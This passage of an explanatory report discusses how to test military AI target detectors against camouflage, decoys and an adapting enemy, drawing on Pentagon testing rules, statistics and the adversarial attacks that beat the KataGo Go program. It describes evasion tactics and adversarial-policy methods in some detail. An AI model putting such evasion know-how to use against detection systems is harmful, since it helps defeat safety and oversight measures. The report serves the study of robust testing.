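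The shed still hides the turret and most of the hull, which a detector may need in order to recognise a tank. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how cages or sheds affect recognition models. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* provides the nearest evidence, a TNO experiment in which camouflage hid the details that distinguish similar vehicles. A shed probably hides more of those details than a net does. But a drone that only needs to find "a vehicle" might be less affected, especially if the covered tank is leading a column down a road.

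Sheds also differ from one another, because crews weld them from whatever metal they have. The third one to appear was visibly taller than the first two, so a model trained on those two might not have recognised it. Ukraine responds by collecting as many images as possible. The Snake Island Institute reports that soldiers have for years uploaded pictures of Russian equipment to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, and that developers now use them to train drones. US companies often rely on synthetic or public images instead. The institute thinks AI has difficulty keeping up with new vehicles and camouflage even with Ukraine's collection, though it gives no failure rates.

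### Settings kept back for war

An enemy can also prepare something new before a war and hide it. One example is wartime reserve modes, which are radar and radio settings that a force withholds in peacetime because they work best against an opponent who has never encountered them. The term is part of official US doctrine and appears in *JP 3-13.1*, a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual on electronic warfare.

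An aircraft's warning receiver identifies a radar by measuring features such as its frequency and the interval between its pulses, then comparing them with a library of recorded signals. If an air-defence radar uses one set of intervals in every exercise and a different set on the first night of a war, the library will have no entry for the new signal. A machine-learning classifier trained on the same recordings will have seen no examples of it either.

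In this case the enemy has kept the new setting out of every sample that testers could collect, so even ten thousand successful trials on peacetime recordings would be no evidence about how the classifier handles it. The enemy isn't responding to a test, and may know nothing about the classifier. It also can't easily check whether the switch will work, since transmitting the signal might reveal the setting.

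The secret usually lasts only until the first use, after which the other side can record the signal. In the Second World War, Britain similarly held back chaff, strips of foil that aircraft drop to create false radar echoes. It waited more than a year, partly for fear that Germany would copy it, and first used it over Hamburg in July 1943. Old countermeasures can also return. The Kyiv Independent describes a revival of chaff, now made of tiny glass fibres coated in aluminium. Testers trying to guess hidden measures could therefore start with old ones, and with any settings an enemy's radar can physically transmit.

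### Marines in a cardboard box

A new tactic may not need new equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Waveforms and Wits* describes US "Wild Weasel" aircraft, which hunted missile batteries and listened for a radar signal that meant a launch was imminent. The missile crews learned to exploit the aircraft's reliance on that signal by sending it without firing, or by firing first and switching on the tracking radar at the last moment.

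US Marines did something similar to an experimental AI system from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Futurism's *Marines Evaded Military Robot Hiding Inside Cardboard Box*, eight Marines spent six days helping to train the system to detect people, then made a game of beating it. Business Insider, which quotes the book, reports that they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it.

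Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight Marines. According to Scharre, it had learned to detect people walking, and these Marines were not walking in any way it had been trained on.

The system might have performed very well on a random sample of pedestrians, but that result would not have predicted its performance against eight Marines who had a day to try to evade it. The Marines did no computation, but six days with the system had presumably given them a good idea of what it looked for.

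This is still an anecdote about one old prototype. Eight successes, some by Marines working in pairs, don't give a reliable failure rate, and a current detector may have no trouble with somersaults. A soldier under fire would also find it hard to somersault for 300 metres. Any human guard watching the video of the Marines would have noticed them.

### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

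Researchers have studied this type of failure much more carefully in Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

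The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It first learned to make KataGo end the game too early. This method won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. Training the adversary to do this took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked the method with a hard rule about when KataGo could pass, then ran the same training again.

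This time the adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it before KataGo reacted. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched about ten million positions per move. The adversary is not good at Go, since it loses to human amateurs. Human experts have since learned the ring attack and used it to beat several top programs without computer help.

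KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Such rings rarely appeared in those games, but the adversary later tried to create one in every game it played. One estimate, from a comment in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, is that rings appeared in much less than a few tenths of a percent of the self-play games. If they appeared in one game in 10,000, a random sample of 299 games would have had a 97% chance of containing none.

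Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained new attackers against each defended program and let the program search 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games lost to the earlier attack | Games lost to a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on positions with rings | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few percent | 42% |
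| A different type of neural network | 2.5%, with much less search | 78% |

The defences did increase the computing needed to find new attacks. One attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But most of the new attacks were still rings, with differences in shape that a human would find trivial.

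KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. There are an enormous number of ways to fight over a ring, and each adversary probably finds only one or two, so patching those leaves the rest. One attack didn't involve a ring. It exploited a rule against repeating positions to make KataGo give away two stones. The developer's best guess is that the network never learned when the rule matters because it so rarely does.

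A later network, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), did better against the old attack. It combines layers that focus on local patterns with layers that relate distant parts of the board. In 720 games from 24 positions in which a ring had already begun, the attack succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a comparable network without the added layers. Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network. All of Tseng's defences failed that test, and no published defence seems to have passed it.

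Such a search would be much harder for an army. It can't run thousands of trials against a fixed copy of an enemy's detector unless it recovers one, and it can't reset real trucks after each loss. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how quickly an army would discover a winning tactic, but better evidence that one can exist even when a system's average performance is excellent. The ring attack also worked on programs that the adversary had never trained against, so an army might get some use out of a substitute detector.

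### Estimating the chance of something unseen

A random sample contains some information about what it missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the types that appeared exactly once:

chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ types seen once / number of trials

Suppose testers film 300 vehicles and five types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next vehicle is a new type is 5/300, or about 1.7%. This is because five of the 300 vehicles would have been a new type to someone who had seen only the other 299, and the next vehicle on the same road should be about as likely to be new.

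If the detector missed every vehicle of an unseen type, those vehicles would add about 1.7 percentage points to its failure rate. This estimate is based on a count of only five, so the true figure could easily be twice as high.

The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort examples into types. Suppose the five types seen only once are home-made sheds, each a different shape. If testers instead count "tank under a shed" as one type, it appears five times, no type appears only once, and the estimate drops to zero. The coarser sorting is better if learning one shed teaches the detector the others; otherwise the finer sorting is better. Testers can find out by training the detector on some sheds and testing it on the rest.

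The estimate works only if new vehicles come from the same mix as the sample. That is roughly true when the new types are farm trucks and odd conversions that appear on the roads a few at a time, but not when the enemy adds types in response to the detector. If Russia put a new kind of cover on one vehicle in five next month, the chance of meeting an unseen type would be at least 20%, and no amount of footage from this month could have shown that. With a wartime reserve mode, a radar setting kept unused until war, the sample might contain no singletons (types seen only once). The estimate would then be zero even if the enemy were about to switch every radar to that mode.

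### Models of an enemy who responds

One way to include the response in the calculation is strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in *Strategic Classification* (2015). It is a game between a Jury, which chooses a classifier, and a Contestant, who sees the classifier and then changes the inputs. Changing an input x into y has a cost c(x, y), so the Contestant makes the change only if a better classification is worth more than that cost. The Jury tries to choose a classifier that will still be accurate after the changes.

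Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone reports an object as a military truck if it scores at least 0.5. Each day a crew spends changing a truck's appearance lowers its score by 0.1, and crews are willing to spend up to three days. They can therefore bring a truck that starts at 0.75 down to 0.45, and it escapes detection. If the developer expects this and sets the threshold at 0.4, hiding the same truck would take more than three days, so the crew has no reason to start. But the drone will now also report every barn and civilian van that scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and their owners don't know that they need to change how their property looks.

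This calculation is easy because a single score and a fixed price per day describe everything the crew can do. In general, *Strategic Classification* proves that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a similar assumption, that no efficient method exists even for finding a locally optimal classifier, meaning one that no small change would improve. These are worst-case results, so particular military problems could be easier. A bigger difficulty is that a developer would have to know what crews can change and how much effort they will spend, and an enemy hides that information.

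Strategic classification is part of a wider theory called performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out in 2020. The theory covers any case where using a model changes the data it will be used on. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises it as a search for a stable point, where predictions remain accurate after people have acted on them. If D(m) is the mix of cases that results from using model m, then m is stable when retraining on D(m) produces m again. A tester would like to find such a point because a failure rate measured there would remain accurate when the model is in use.

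Suppose, again with invented numbers, that s is the share of trucks with a new kind of cover and f is the share of covered trucks that the detector misses. Crews use more covers when covers work, and developers put more effort into covers when they are common:

s = 10% + 0.5 × f

f = 60% − 0.8 × s

At first, 10% of trucks have covers, and the trained detector misses 52% of those. Crews respond by covering 36% of trucks. Retraining cuts the miss rate to about 31%, so crews cover only 26%, and after a few more rounds the figures settle at about 29% covered and 37% of those missed. Covered trucks that the detector misses rise from 5.2% of all trucks at the start to 10.6% at the end, so a test in the first month would have understated the problem by about half.

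If the crews are three times as responsive, so that s = 10% + 1.5 × f, the share jumps from 10% to 88%, and retraining on so many covered trucks brings the miss rate down to zero. The share then falls back to 10%, the detector gets worse at spotting covers, and the cycle starts again. No test result stays correct for more than one round. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this contrast, showing that repeated retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model, given certain conditions on how the model measures error.

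*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to the search for a stable point and recommends continuous work by institutions instead. That seems right for war, where the enemy can invent new kinds of cover as well as use more or less of the old kinds. In the Go experiments, attacks still worked after nine rounds of attack and retraining, even though the rules of the game never changed.

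### How long test evidence lasts

The war in Ukraine gives a rough idea of how quickly new equipment appears. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, estimated that the two sides developed new drones and defences against them on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. The war correspondent David Kirichenko said the cycle usually took a few months but sometimes only a few weeks. CEPA's *What Makes Ukrainian Defense Technology So Effective?* describes Ukrainian design cycles as lasting weeks rather than years.

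These figures are expert impressions of drones and jammers, and there seem to be no comparable public figures for how long an enemy takes to respond to an updated detector. Repainting vehicles could be faster than fielding a new drone, since a crew can repaint a truck in a day, but finding out which paint fools the detector could take longer.

If the cycle lasts T and testers need time d after each change to gather new evidence, their evidence is current for at most 1 − d/T of the time. At 20 trials a day, completing 299 trials without a failure takes 15 days, longer than a two-week cycle. Under a three-month cycle, the evidence from the same test would be current for about 84% of the time. If retraining and approval added another month, the figure would fall to about half.

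Testers may not have to repeat everything after each change, because some evidence goes out of date faster than the rest. The share of tanks under sheds can change in a week. The rate at which an unchanged detector misses ordinary trucks in snow should stay the same for years, but testers need to check it again as soon as someone retrains the detector to recognise sheds.

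## What official testing rules require

The Pentagon has rules on what testers must check before a weapon goes into use. It clearly expected the enemy to respond when it wrote them, but the rules don't make clear who should test a detector against a net, a decoy or a coat of paint.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. The first version, from 2012, required measures to "ensure" that a weapon worked as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), changed this passage in two places. The measures must now "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon works, and the adversaries are now described as "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

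Both changes make the requirement easier to meet. Nobody can ensure that a detector will withstand an enemy who can do anything, since enough perfect decoys would defeat any detector. The phrase "realistic and practicable" limits what testers have to consider, much as a threat model does. Paint and nets are obviously practicable. Computed patterns probably are too, because researchers have made them with public detectors and ordinary printers.

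The directive does not specify a failure rate or a confidence level for "sufficient confidence". It ties the standard of testing to the consequences of a mistake, so the officials who review a weapon have to decide how much evidence is enough. They could accept 299 failure-free trials for one system and require 2,995 for another.

The directive's section on testing still has the older wording. Its aim is "to ensure" that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, with no limit on the countermeasures. This may be an editing slip, since Lawfare describes the 2023 update as an attempt to clarify the policy with little change in substance. Still, a programme manager who wanted less testing could cite the newer wording against a tester who cited this section to ask for more.

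The glossary's definition of "failure" lists causes ranging from human error and software bugs to "jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures or actions, or unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The list therefore includes both decoys that an enemy built on purpose and surprises that nobody planned. It also suggests that a detector has failed if it mistakes a plywood tank for a real one, even if a person labelling the photograph would have made the same mistake.

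The same definition is stricter about wrong strikes than about missed targets. To minimise failure, designers must reduce "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, which arguably includes a plywood decoy tank. A drone that flies past a striped truck has not used force, so under the definition the miss matters only if it endangers the mission.

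### When the enemy changes something

The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can reprogram a system quickly on new data. This is sensible for a detector that may encounter repainted trucks, because a run of clean trials or a worst-case score doesn't show how long it would take to recover from a new pattern. But the directive requires only "sufficient rapidity" and sets no deadline. A system that took two months to retrain might pass, although experts put the cycle of new drones and countermeasures in Ukraine at as little as two weeks.

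After a weapon enters service, the organisation that owns it must watch for changes in the "operational environment" that call for more testing. Such changes would seem to include new paint on enemy trucks.

The rules are less clear on whether new paint would also require fresh approval. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. A modified version needs a new review if the "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Because this applies to modified versions, a force might need a new review if it retrained its detector to recognise stripes, but might not if it left the detector alone. Reviewers could avoid this odd result by approving the weapon for a wide range of enemy paint from the start. The deputy secretary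 of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected don't need the senior review, but the testing requirements still apply to them. This group would probably include a drone like the Hornet if US forces used it, because its operator reportedly selects an object before it dives.

### Manual 5000.101

Testers get more detailed instructions from Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect in December 2024. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as truck detectors usually do. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions.

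The manual covers two types of testing. Operational testing checks whether a system does its job in realistic conditions with typical users. Live-fire testing checks whether equipment survives an attack and whether a weapon does enough damage. For AI, live-fire testing now includes attacks on the model.

Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. It must contain examples like those in the training data, plus "out-of-distribution samples" to show "robustness to diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". Testers use this dataset for both types of testing.

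For both types of testing, the manual lists robustness against adversarial inputs among the measures, and test plans must account for conditions, such as data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), that could push a system outside its expected limits. Only the live-fire testing procedures mention evasion by name, and they require testers to include it along with several other techniques. The manual defines evasion as "a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive AI systems" so that they produce inaccurate results or fail to do their job.

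The words "camouflage" and "decoy" do not appear in the manual, but camouflage fits both passages. A howitzer under a net is out of distribution if the model's training data included no nets. It is also evasion if the crew hung the net to fool a drone's software. The categories overlap because being out of distribution depends on the training data, while evasion depends on the enemy's intent.

The table applies both passages to several conditions. Some entries are judgements.

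| Condition | Out of distribution? | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|
| A net, with no nets in the training images | Yes | Only if the crew meant to fool software |
| A net, with many nets in the training images | No | Only if the crew meant to fool software |
| Zebra stripes | Yes, until developers retrain the model | Probably |
| A computed pattern | Usually | Yes |
| A mannequin by the road | Probably | Unclear |
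| An advance timed for snow, with snow in the training images | No | Yes, if the enemy wants to escape detection by software |
| A new truck that is cheaper to run | Often | No |

Waiting for snow is the hardest case to classify. The rule on out-of-distribution samples doesn't cover it, because nothing about the images is new. Live-fire testers could read "evasion" broadly enough to include it, but they might not think to, because the other techniques on their list involve tampering with data or extracting information.

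A test team could follow both passages without ever testing a net. The manual doesn't specify how many out-of-distribution samples to include, what they should depict, or how well the model must do on them. Operational testers could comply by using only snow and mud for those samples and trying some digitally altered images, and live-fire testers could comply by trying a computed patch.

Even if testers included nets, a single overall score could hide poor results on netted trucks, just as it can hide poor results in snow. The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions over a particular dataset, so a detector that often missed netted trucks could still score well if the dataset contained few of them.

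A careful team could avoid these problems within the rules. A single group plans both types of testing, and it must include AI experts. Testers must also collect evidence across the "full space" of conditions in which a system operates, which would include nets in any war where the enemy uses them. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the real environment. But it doesn't make anyone responsible for testing conditions that the enemy chooses.

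The manual defines security as resistance to "intentional, unauthorized" acts meant to damage a system. A Russian crew needs no authorisation to paint stripes on its own truck, and the paint never touches the drone. On a literal reading, the stripes could be evasion without being a security problem, so a security team would have some grounds for leaving them to somebody else.

### Threat reports, software tools and Britain

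US rules also require test plans to address validated threats, which intelligence officials have assessed and confirmed, and their countermeasures. This works reasonably well for a new missile, which takes years to build and test. It works less well for paint, which a crew can apply in a day. Russian crews might switch to another pattern before testers received a validated assessment of zebra stripes.

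The Pentagon's JATIC programme, which provides open-source tools for testing AI models, similarly has separate packages for natural and adversarial robustness. The Natural Robustness Toolkit changes images to imitate effects such as weather or a different sensor, while HEART computes attacks on a model. A tester interested in netting would have to decide which of these to adapt, or photograph real nets.

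The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, puts a set of ethical principles into practice. One of them requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. This single requirement covers ordinary failures and attacks together, but it doesn't tell a team how to test a system on a howitzer covered with netting.

### What is in force in late 2026

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is probably still current, although an update was due by 3 September 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. No updated version seems to be public. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) described the 2023 version as the current one in June.

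An unpublished change remains possible. The Pentagon must by law notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but that notice might not be made public.

The order to update the directive does not mention its definitions, but some commentators have called for revising them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for a new definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Both proposals concern what counts as an autonomous weapon, so they would not obviously affect how the directive treats decoys or camouflage.

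CSIS notes that the directive is on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A yearly review is still slow compared with the pace of adaptation in the war in Ukraine. An enemy that adapts every two weeks to three months could do so four to 26 times between reviews.

The memorandum's own definition of robustness, which may influence the new directive, is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The definition does not depend on motive, so it covers stripes, snow and steel sheds, and a tester who used it would not have to work out why a truck was striped. But it sets no minimum level of performance, so someone would still have to choose one.

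The White House also ordered the Pentagon to update its related policies to match the new guidance once it is out, which could mean revising Manual 5000.101. Defence and intelligence officials had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods may be classified, in which case outsiders may never learn how they handle camouflage.

Under the directive, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves both the operational and the live-fire test plans for major weapons, so it is well placed to notice when each team has left camouflage for the other to test. But it now has fewer people to read the plans. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size.

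The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has also found problems with the testing rules. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a news report on one of its audits, describes 13 recommendations, including updating the Pentagon's testing policies.

A reorganisation may also change who does the testing. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a plan for a new autonomous warfare command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one organisation for developmental testing and another, Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare, for operational testing, training and deployment. If the same task force tests and deploys drones, its testers could learn about enemy paint quickly, but it would also be judging weapons it wants to deploy. A Senate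 proposal would give operational test authority to a similar new command, though the proposal was not yet law in October.

Some project teams may not be following the rules closely. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. But if nobody monitors a fielded detector, its owners may not find out that enemy trucks have new paint until the drones start missing the trucks.

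## Which claim should cover enemy-chosen conditions

Under the US rules, operational testers and live-fire testers could each leave it to the other to test the weapon against a howitzer under camouflage netting. There are at least four ways to decide which claim covers this case. Testers could count deception as part of ordinary use, add it to the attacks in the adversarial claim, make a separate claim about each condition, or sort the conditions by whether the enemy can produce more of them in response to the weapon.

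### Deception as ordinary use

The argument for using the statistical claim is that an army at war should expect deception as well as natural conditions such as mud. The law allows deception within limits. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war, such as hiding a howitzer under a net, but forbids perfidy. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a guide from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of permitted ruses. Perfidy means abusing the protections of the law to win an enemy's trust, for example by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* also gives the examples of feigning surrender, injury or civilian status.

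If deception is a normal part of war, it seems that a fair sample of ordinary use has to include it. But testers can't use the law to estimate how often each kind of deception will occur. A computed pattern is as lawful as a camouflage net, however badly it affects the detector. An enemy may also break the law, so testers can't rule out fake ambulances.

Older research on automatic target recognition, software that identifies military vehicles in sensor images, also grouped camouflage with ordinary variation. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak et al., 1993) reports tests of a radar-based recogniser on targets with and without radar camouflage. MSTAR, a US research programme of the 1990s, tested recognisers in "extended operating conditions" beyond the standard set-up. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore,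 1996) summarises these as changes in viewing angle, moving parts such as turrets, attached equipment, partial cover, and differences between vehicles of the same type. It does not name camouflage in this list, though a net could count as partial cover.

Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, groups radar-scattering nets with fuel drums, towing cables and toolboxes, all of which change how a tank looks to radar. He notes that an enemy makes some of these changes on purpose. His grouping makes sense for an engineer who wants to know why two images of the same tank differ, but a statistical claim also needs to specify how often tanks will carry nets.

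Testers could get that figure from an opposing force, a unit that plays the enemy. The unit would choose its own nets, routes and decoys instead of following a script, and testers would count how often the detector fails. Nobody seems to have published a failure rate obtained this way for a military detector. The eight Marines who evaded DARPA's robot come closest, but they were a small group and had only about a day to try.

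The main objection is that a real enemy adapts to the weapon, so no fixed sample can represent how often each condition will occur. A defender of this approach can reply that a free-playing opposing force also adapts. This is a good reply, but that adaptation makes the results harder to interpret. In an invented example, a detector misses 1% of trucks until the opposing force discovers a trick on the 150th pass, and 40% from then on.

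| Passes in the whole test | Trucks missed on average |
|---|---|
| 160 | 3.4% |
| 299 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 34% |

The overall failure rate depends mostly on when the testers stop, so they would do better to report separate rates for before and after the discovery, along with how long the discovery took.

The passes are also no longer independent, because a team that has found the trick uses it on every pass. To learn how often an enemy would find such a trick, testers have to count teams instead of trucks. If five separate teams all failed to find one, the zero-failure formula would show, at 95% confidence, only that at least 55% of such teams would fail. Raising that 55% to 95% would take 59 teams, all given the same time and materials and all failing, and few armies could spare that many.

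Simulation would make more teams affordable. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a Washington think tank's study of Pentagon testing, recommends common, validated simulation tools, which might include shared models of adversary threats. An opposing force in a simulator could play thousands of rounds, but it could use only the materials and actions that programmers had included, so it would have no mirror panels if the programmers hadn't thought of them.

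### Deception as an attack

Testers could instead add nets, decoys and bad weather to the actions covered by the adversarial claim. This relies on Gilmer and colleagues' argument that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like. If the enemy picks the condition, testers need to know how the detector performs under the enemy's best choice and can ignore how often each condition occurs. The Pentagon's testing manual arguably allows this, since its definition of evasion covers any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system.

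But if the set of enemy actions has no limits, the worst case is always total failure, as it was with perfect decoys. A crew can park its truck in a barn, where no drone camera will see it. Even for less extreme measures, the United States Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Report on Automatic Target Recognition* found that no single sensor could robustly detect every class of target through camouflage and deceptive clutter.

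As with decoys, the usual remedy is to limit what the threat model lets the attacker do. Some limits follow from the enemy's own needs, since a truck can't deliver supplies while it is hidden in a barn. Others have to be set by estimating the time, money or materials available to the enemy. The table gives an invented example in which testers have measured how often a detector misses trucks after the attacker has done various amounts of work to hide them.

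| What the crew does | Crew-hours per truck | Trucks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1% |
| Adds mud and branches | 1 | 8% |
| Fits a net | 3 | 25% |
| Paints a computed pattern | 10 | 60% |

The worst case is 8% if crews can spend at most two hours on each truck, and 25% if they can spend up to three. Publishing the whole table would be better than choosing one limit, because a commander could look up the row that matches the current enemy and a buyer could compare two detectors row by row.

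The limit should specify whether it applies to each truck or to the whole fleet. An army with 500 trucks and 1,000 crew-hours has an average of two hours per truck, but it doesn't have to divide the hours equally. If it fitted nets to 333 trucks and left the other 167 plain, the detector would miss about 17% of the fleet instead of 8%.

Even with good limits, 8% is only the worst result the testers found. The choice between a two-hour limit and a three-hour limit matters more here than any plausible measurement error, and nobody can find the right limit by testing the detector.

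### A separate claim for each condition

Another way to avoid frequencies is to list the conditions and give a maximum failure rate for each. If a detector fails at most 5% of the time in every listed condition, it fails at most 5% of the time in any mix of them, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The claim would therefore stay true however the enemy changed the mix.

Target-recognition researchers already do part of this by reporting a separate accuracy for each of MSTAR's extended conditions. *ATR performance modeling concepts* (Ross, Baker and colleagues, 2016) describes performance models that take operating conditions as input and return probabilities for a recogniser's output. The full claim would also need a confidence level that holds for all the conditions together, and nobody seems to have published one for a military detector.

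Such a claim takes many trials. Suppose testers list ten conditions and want 95% confidence that none of their ten limits is wrong. The simplest method is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally, which gives 0.5% to each condition. The zero-failure formula then becomes

n = ln(0.05 / 10) / ln(0.95)

or about 103.3. Each condition therefore takes 104 failure-free trials, and all ten take 1,040. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, a US Air Force master's thesis, divides the error in the same way when calculating several confidence intervals at once.

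The testers need fewer trials if they agree to make no claim unless all ten runs are clean. In that case 59 trials per condition are enough, or 590 in all. They could make a false claim only if a condition with a true failure rate above 5% got through its own 59 trials cleanly, and the chance of that is less than 5%. The 450 extra trials in the larger test let them keep the claims for the conditions that passed when another condition fails. A force could then use the detector in snow even if it had failed under nets.

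Combinations make the list much longer. Higdon's example has three factors: turret angle, camouflage, and revetments (man-made barriers that partly hide a vehicle). He criticises the common practice of varying one factor at a time because it provides no results for a camouflaged tank behind a revetment. Seven yes-or-no factors have 128 combinations. At the same joint confidence, each combination would need 153 clean trials, or 19,584 in total.

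Higdon suggests running a chosen 16 of the 128. These are enough to estimate the effect of each factor by itself, as long as combinations of three or more factors have little effect of their own. He writes that they also give the effect of each pair, but seven factors form 21 pairs, and 16 results are too few to separate all of those effects. He demonstrated the benefits of such designs on simulated results. The assumption about combinations is reasonable when nobody is choosing them, but an enemy has a reason to look for a combination that violates it.

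A single named condition can also cover a wide range of difficulty. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of published results on MSTAR images, covers tests in which researchers trained recognisers on views from 17 degrees below the horizontal and tested them at steeper angles. Average accuracy was 98.15% at 30 degrees but only 76.32% at 45. Both results come under "change in viewing angle", so a tester who listed only that phrase could support widely different failure rates by choosing the angle. Each condition therefore needs a stated range.

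The most serious weakness is that the enemy can use something that isn't on the list. Higdon points out that leaving a condition out of a test amounts to assuming that it doesn't affect the final decision. Dudgeon warns that running a recogniser on large data sets may reveal little about situations the data don't contain.

Published lists of test conditions suggest that this risk is real. According to the 2020 survey, the extended conditions that researchers test most often are viewing angle, vehicle version, noise, partial cover and image resolution. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) tests nine conditions, grouped under sensor, target and environment, and *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) tests viewing angle, version and noise. Camouflage isn't a separate condition in any of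 these lists, presumably because researchers test the conditions they have images of or can easily simulate.

Supporters of separate claims can reply that even an incomplete list shows which conditions were tested. If "zebra stripes" isn't on it, a commander who sees striped trucks knows that the test results don't apply to them. This is a real advantage over a single average, which doesn't show what was left out.

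The reply is weaker when the new condition looks like an old one, as when an enemy switches from random to computed splinter camouflage. The 104 trials used a particular mix of patterns, and the enemy can change that mix too. Separate claims therefore remove the need to know how often each condition occurs, but not the need to know how often each pattern occurs within a condition. Pattern frequencies matter little for ordinary nets if most nets affect the detector similarly, but they matter a great deal for computed patterns.

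### Claims about everything within a certain distance

Researchers have tried to do without a list by guaranteeing a model's accuracy on any set of images close enough to the test set. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves such a guarantee for image classifiers. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change needed to turn one set of images into the other. If half the images stay the same and the other half change by two units, the distance is at most one unit.

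Their method alters each picture at random before the model sees it, for example by shifting its colours. Two similar pictures have many of the same random versions, so the model's average accuracy can't differ much between them. This leads to the guarantee

accuracy in use ≥ accuracy in the test − ψ(ε)

where ε is the distance between the two collections and ψ is a function that depends on the type of random change. The guarantee holds for every shift within that distance, whether weather or an attacker caused it. An attacker may even leave some pictures alone and spend the whole allowance on the most vulnerable ones, like the army that put nets on two-thirds of its trucks.

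When the random changes follow a bell curve of width σ, ψ(ε) has a simple formula. The guarantee below assumes 95% test accuracy on the altered pictures.

| Distance from the test images | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.1 × σ | 91% |
| 0.5 × σ | 75% |
| 1 × σ | 57% |
| 2 × σ | 27% |

A larger σ covers a greater distance, but stronger random changes usually make the pictures harder to classify, so the 95% would fall.

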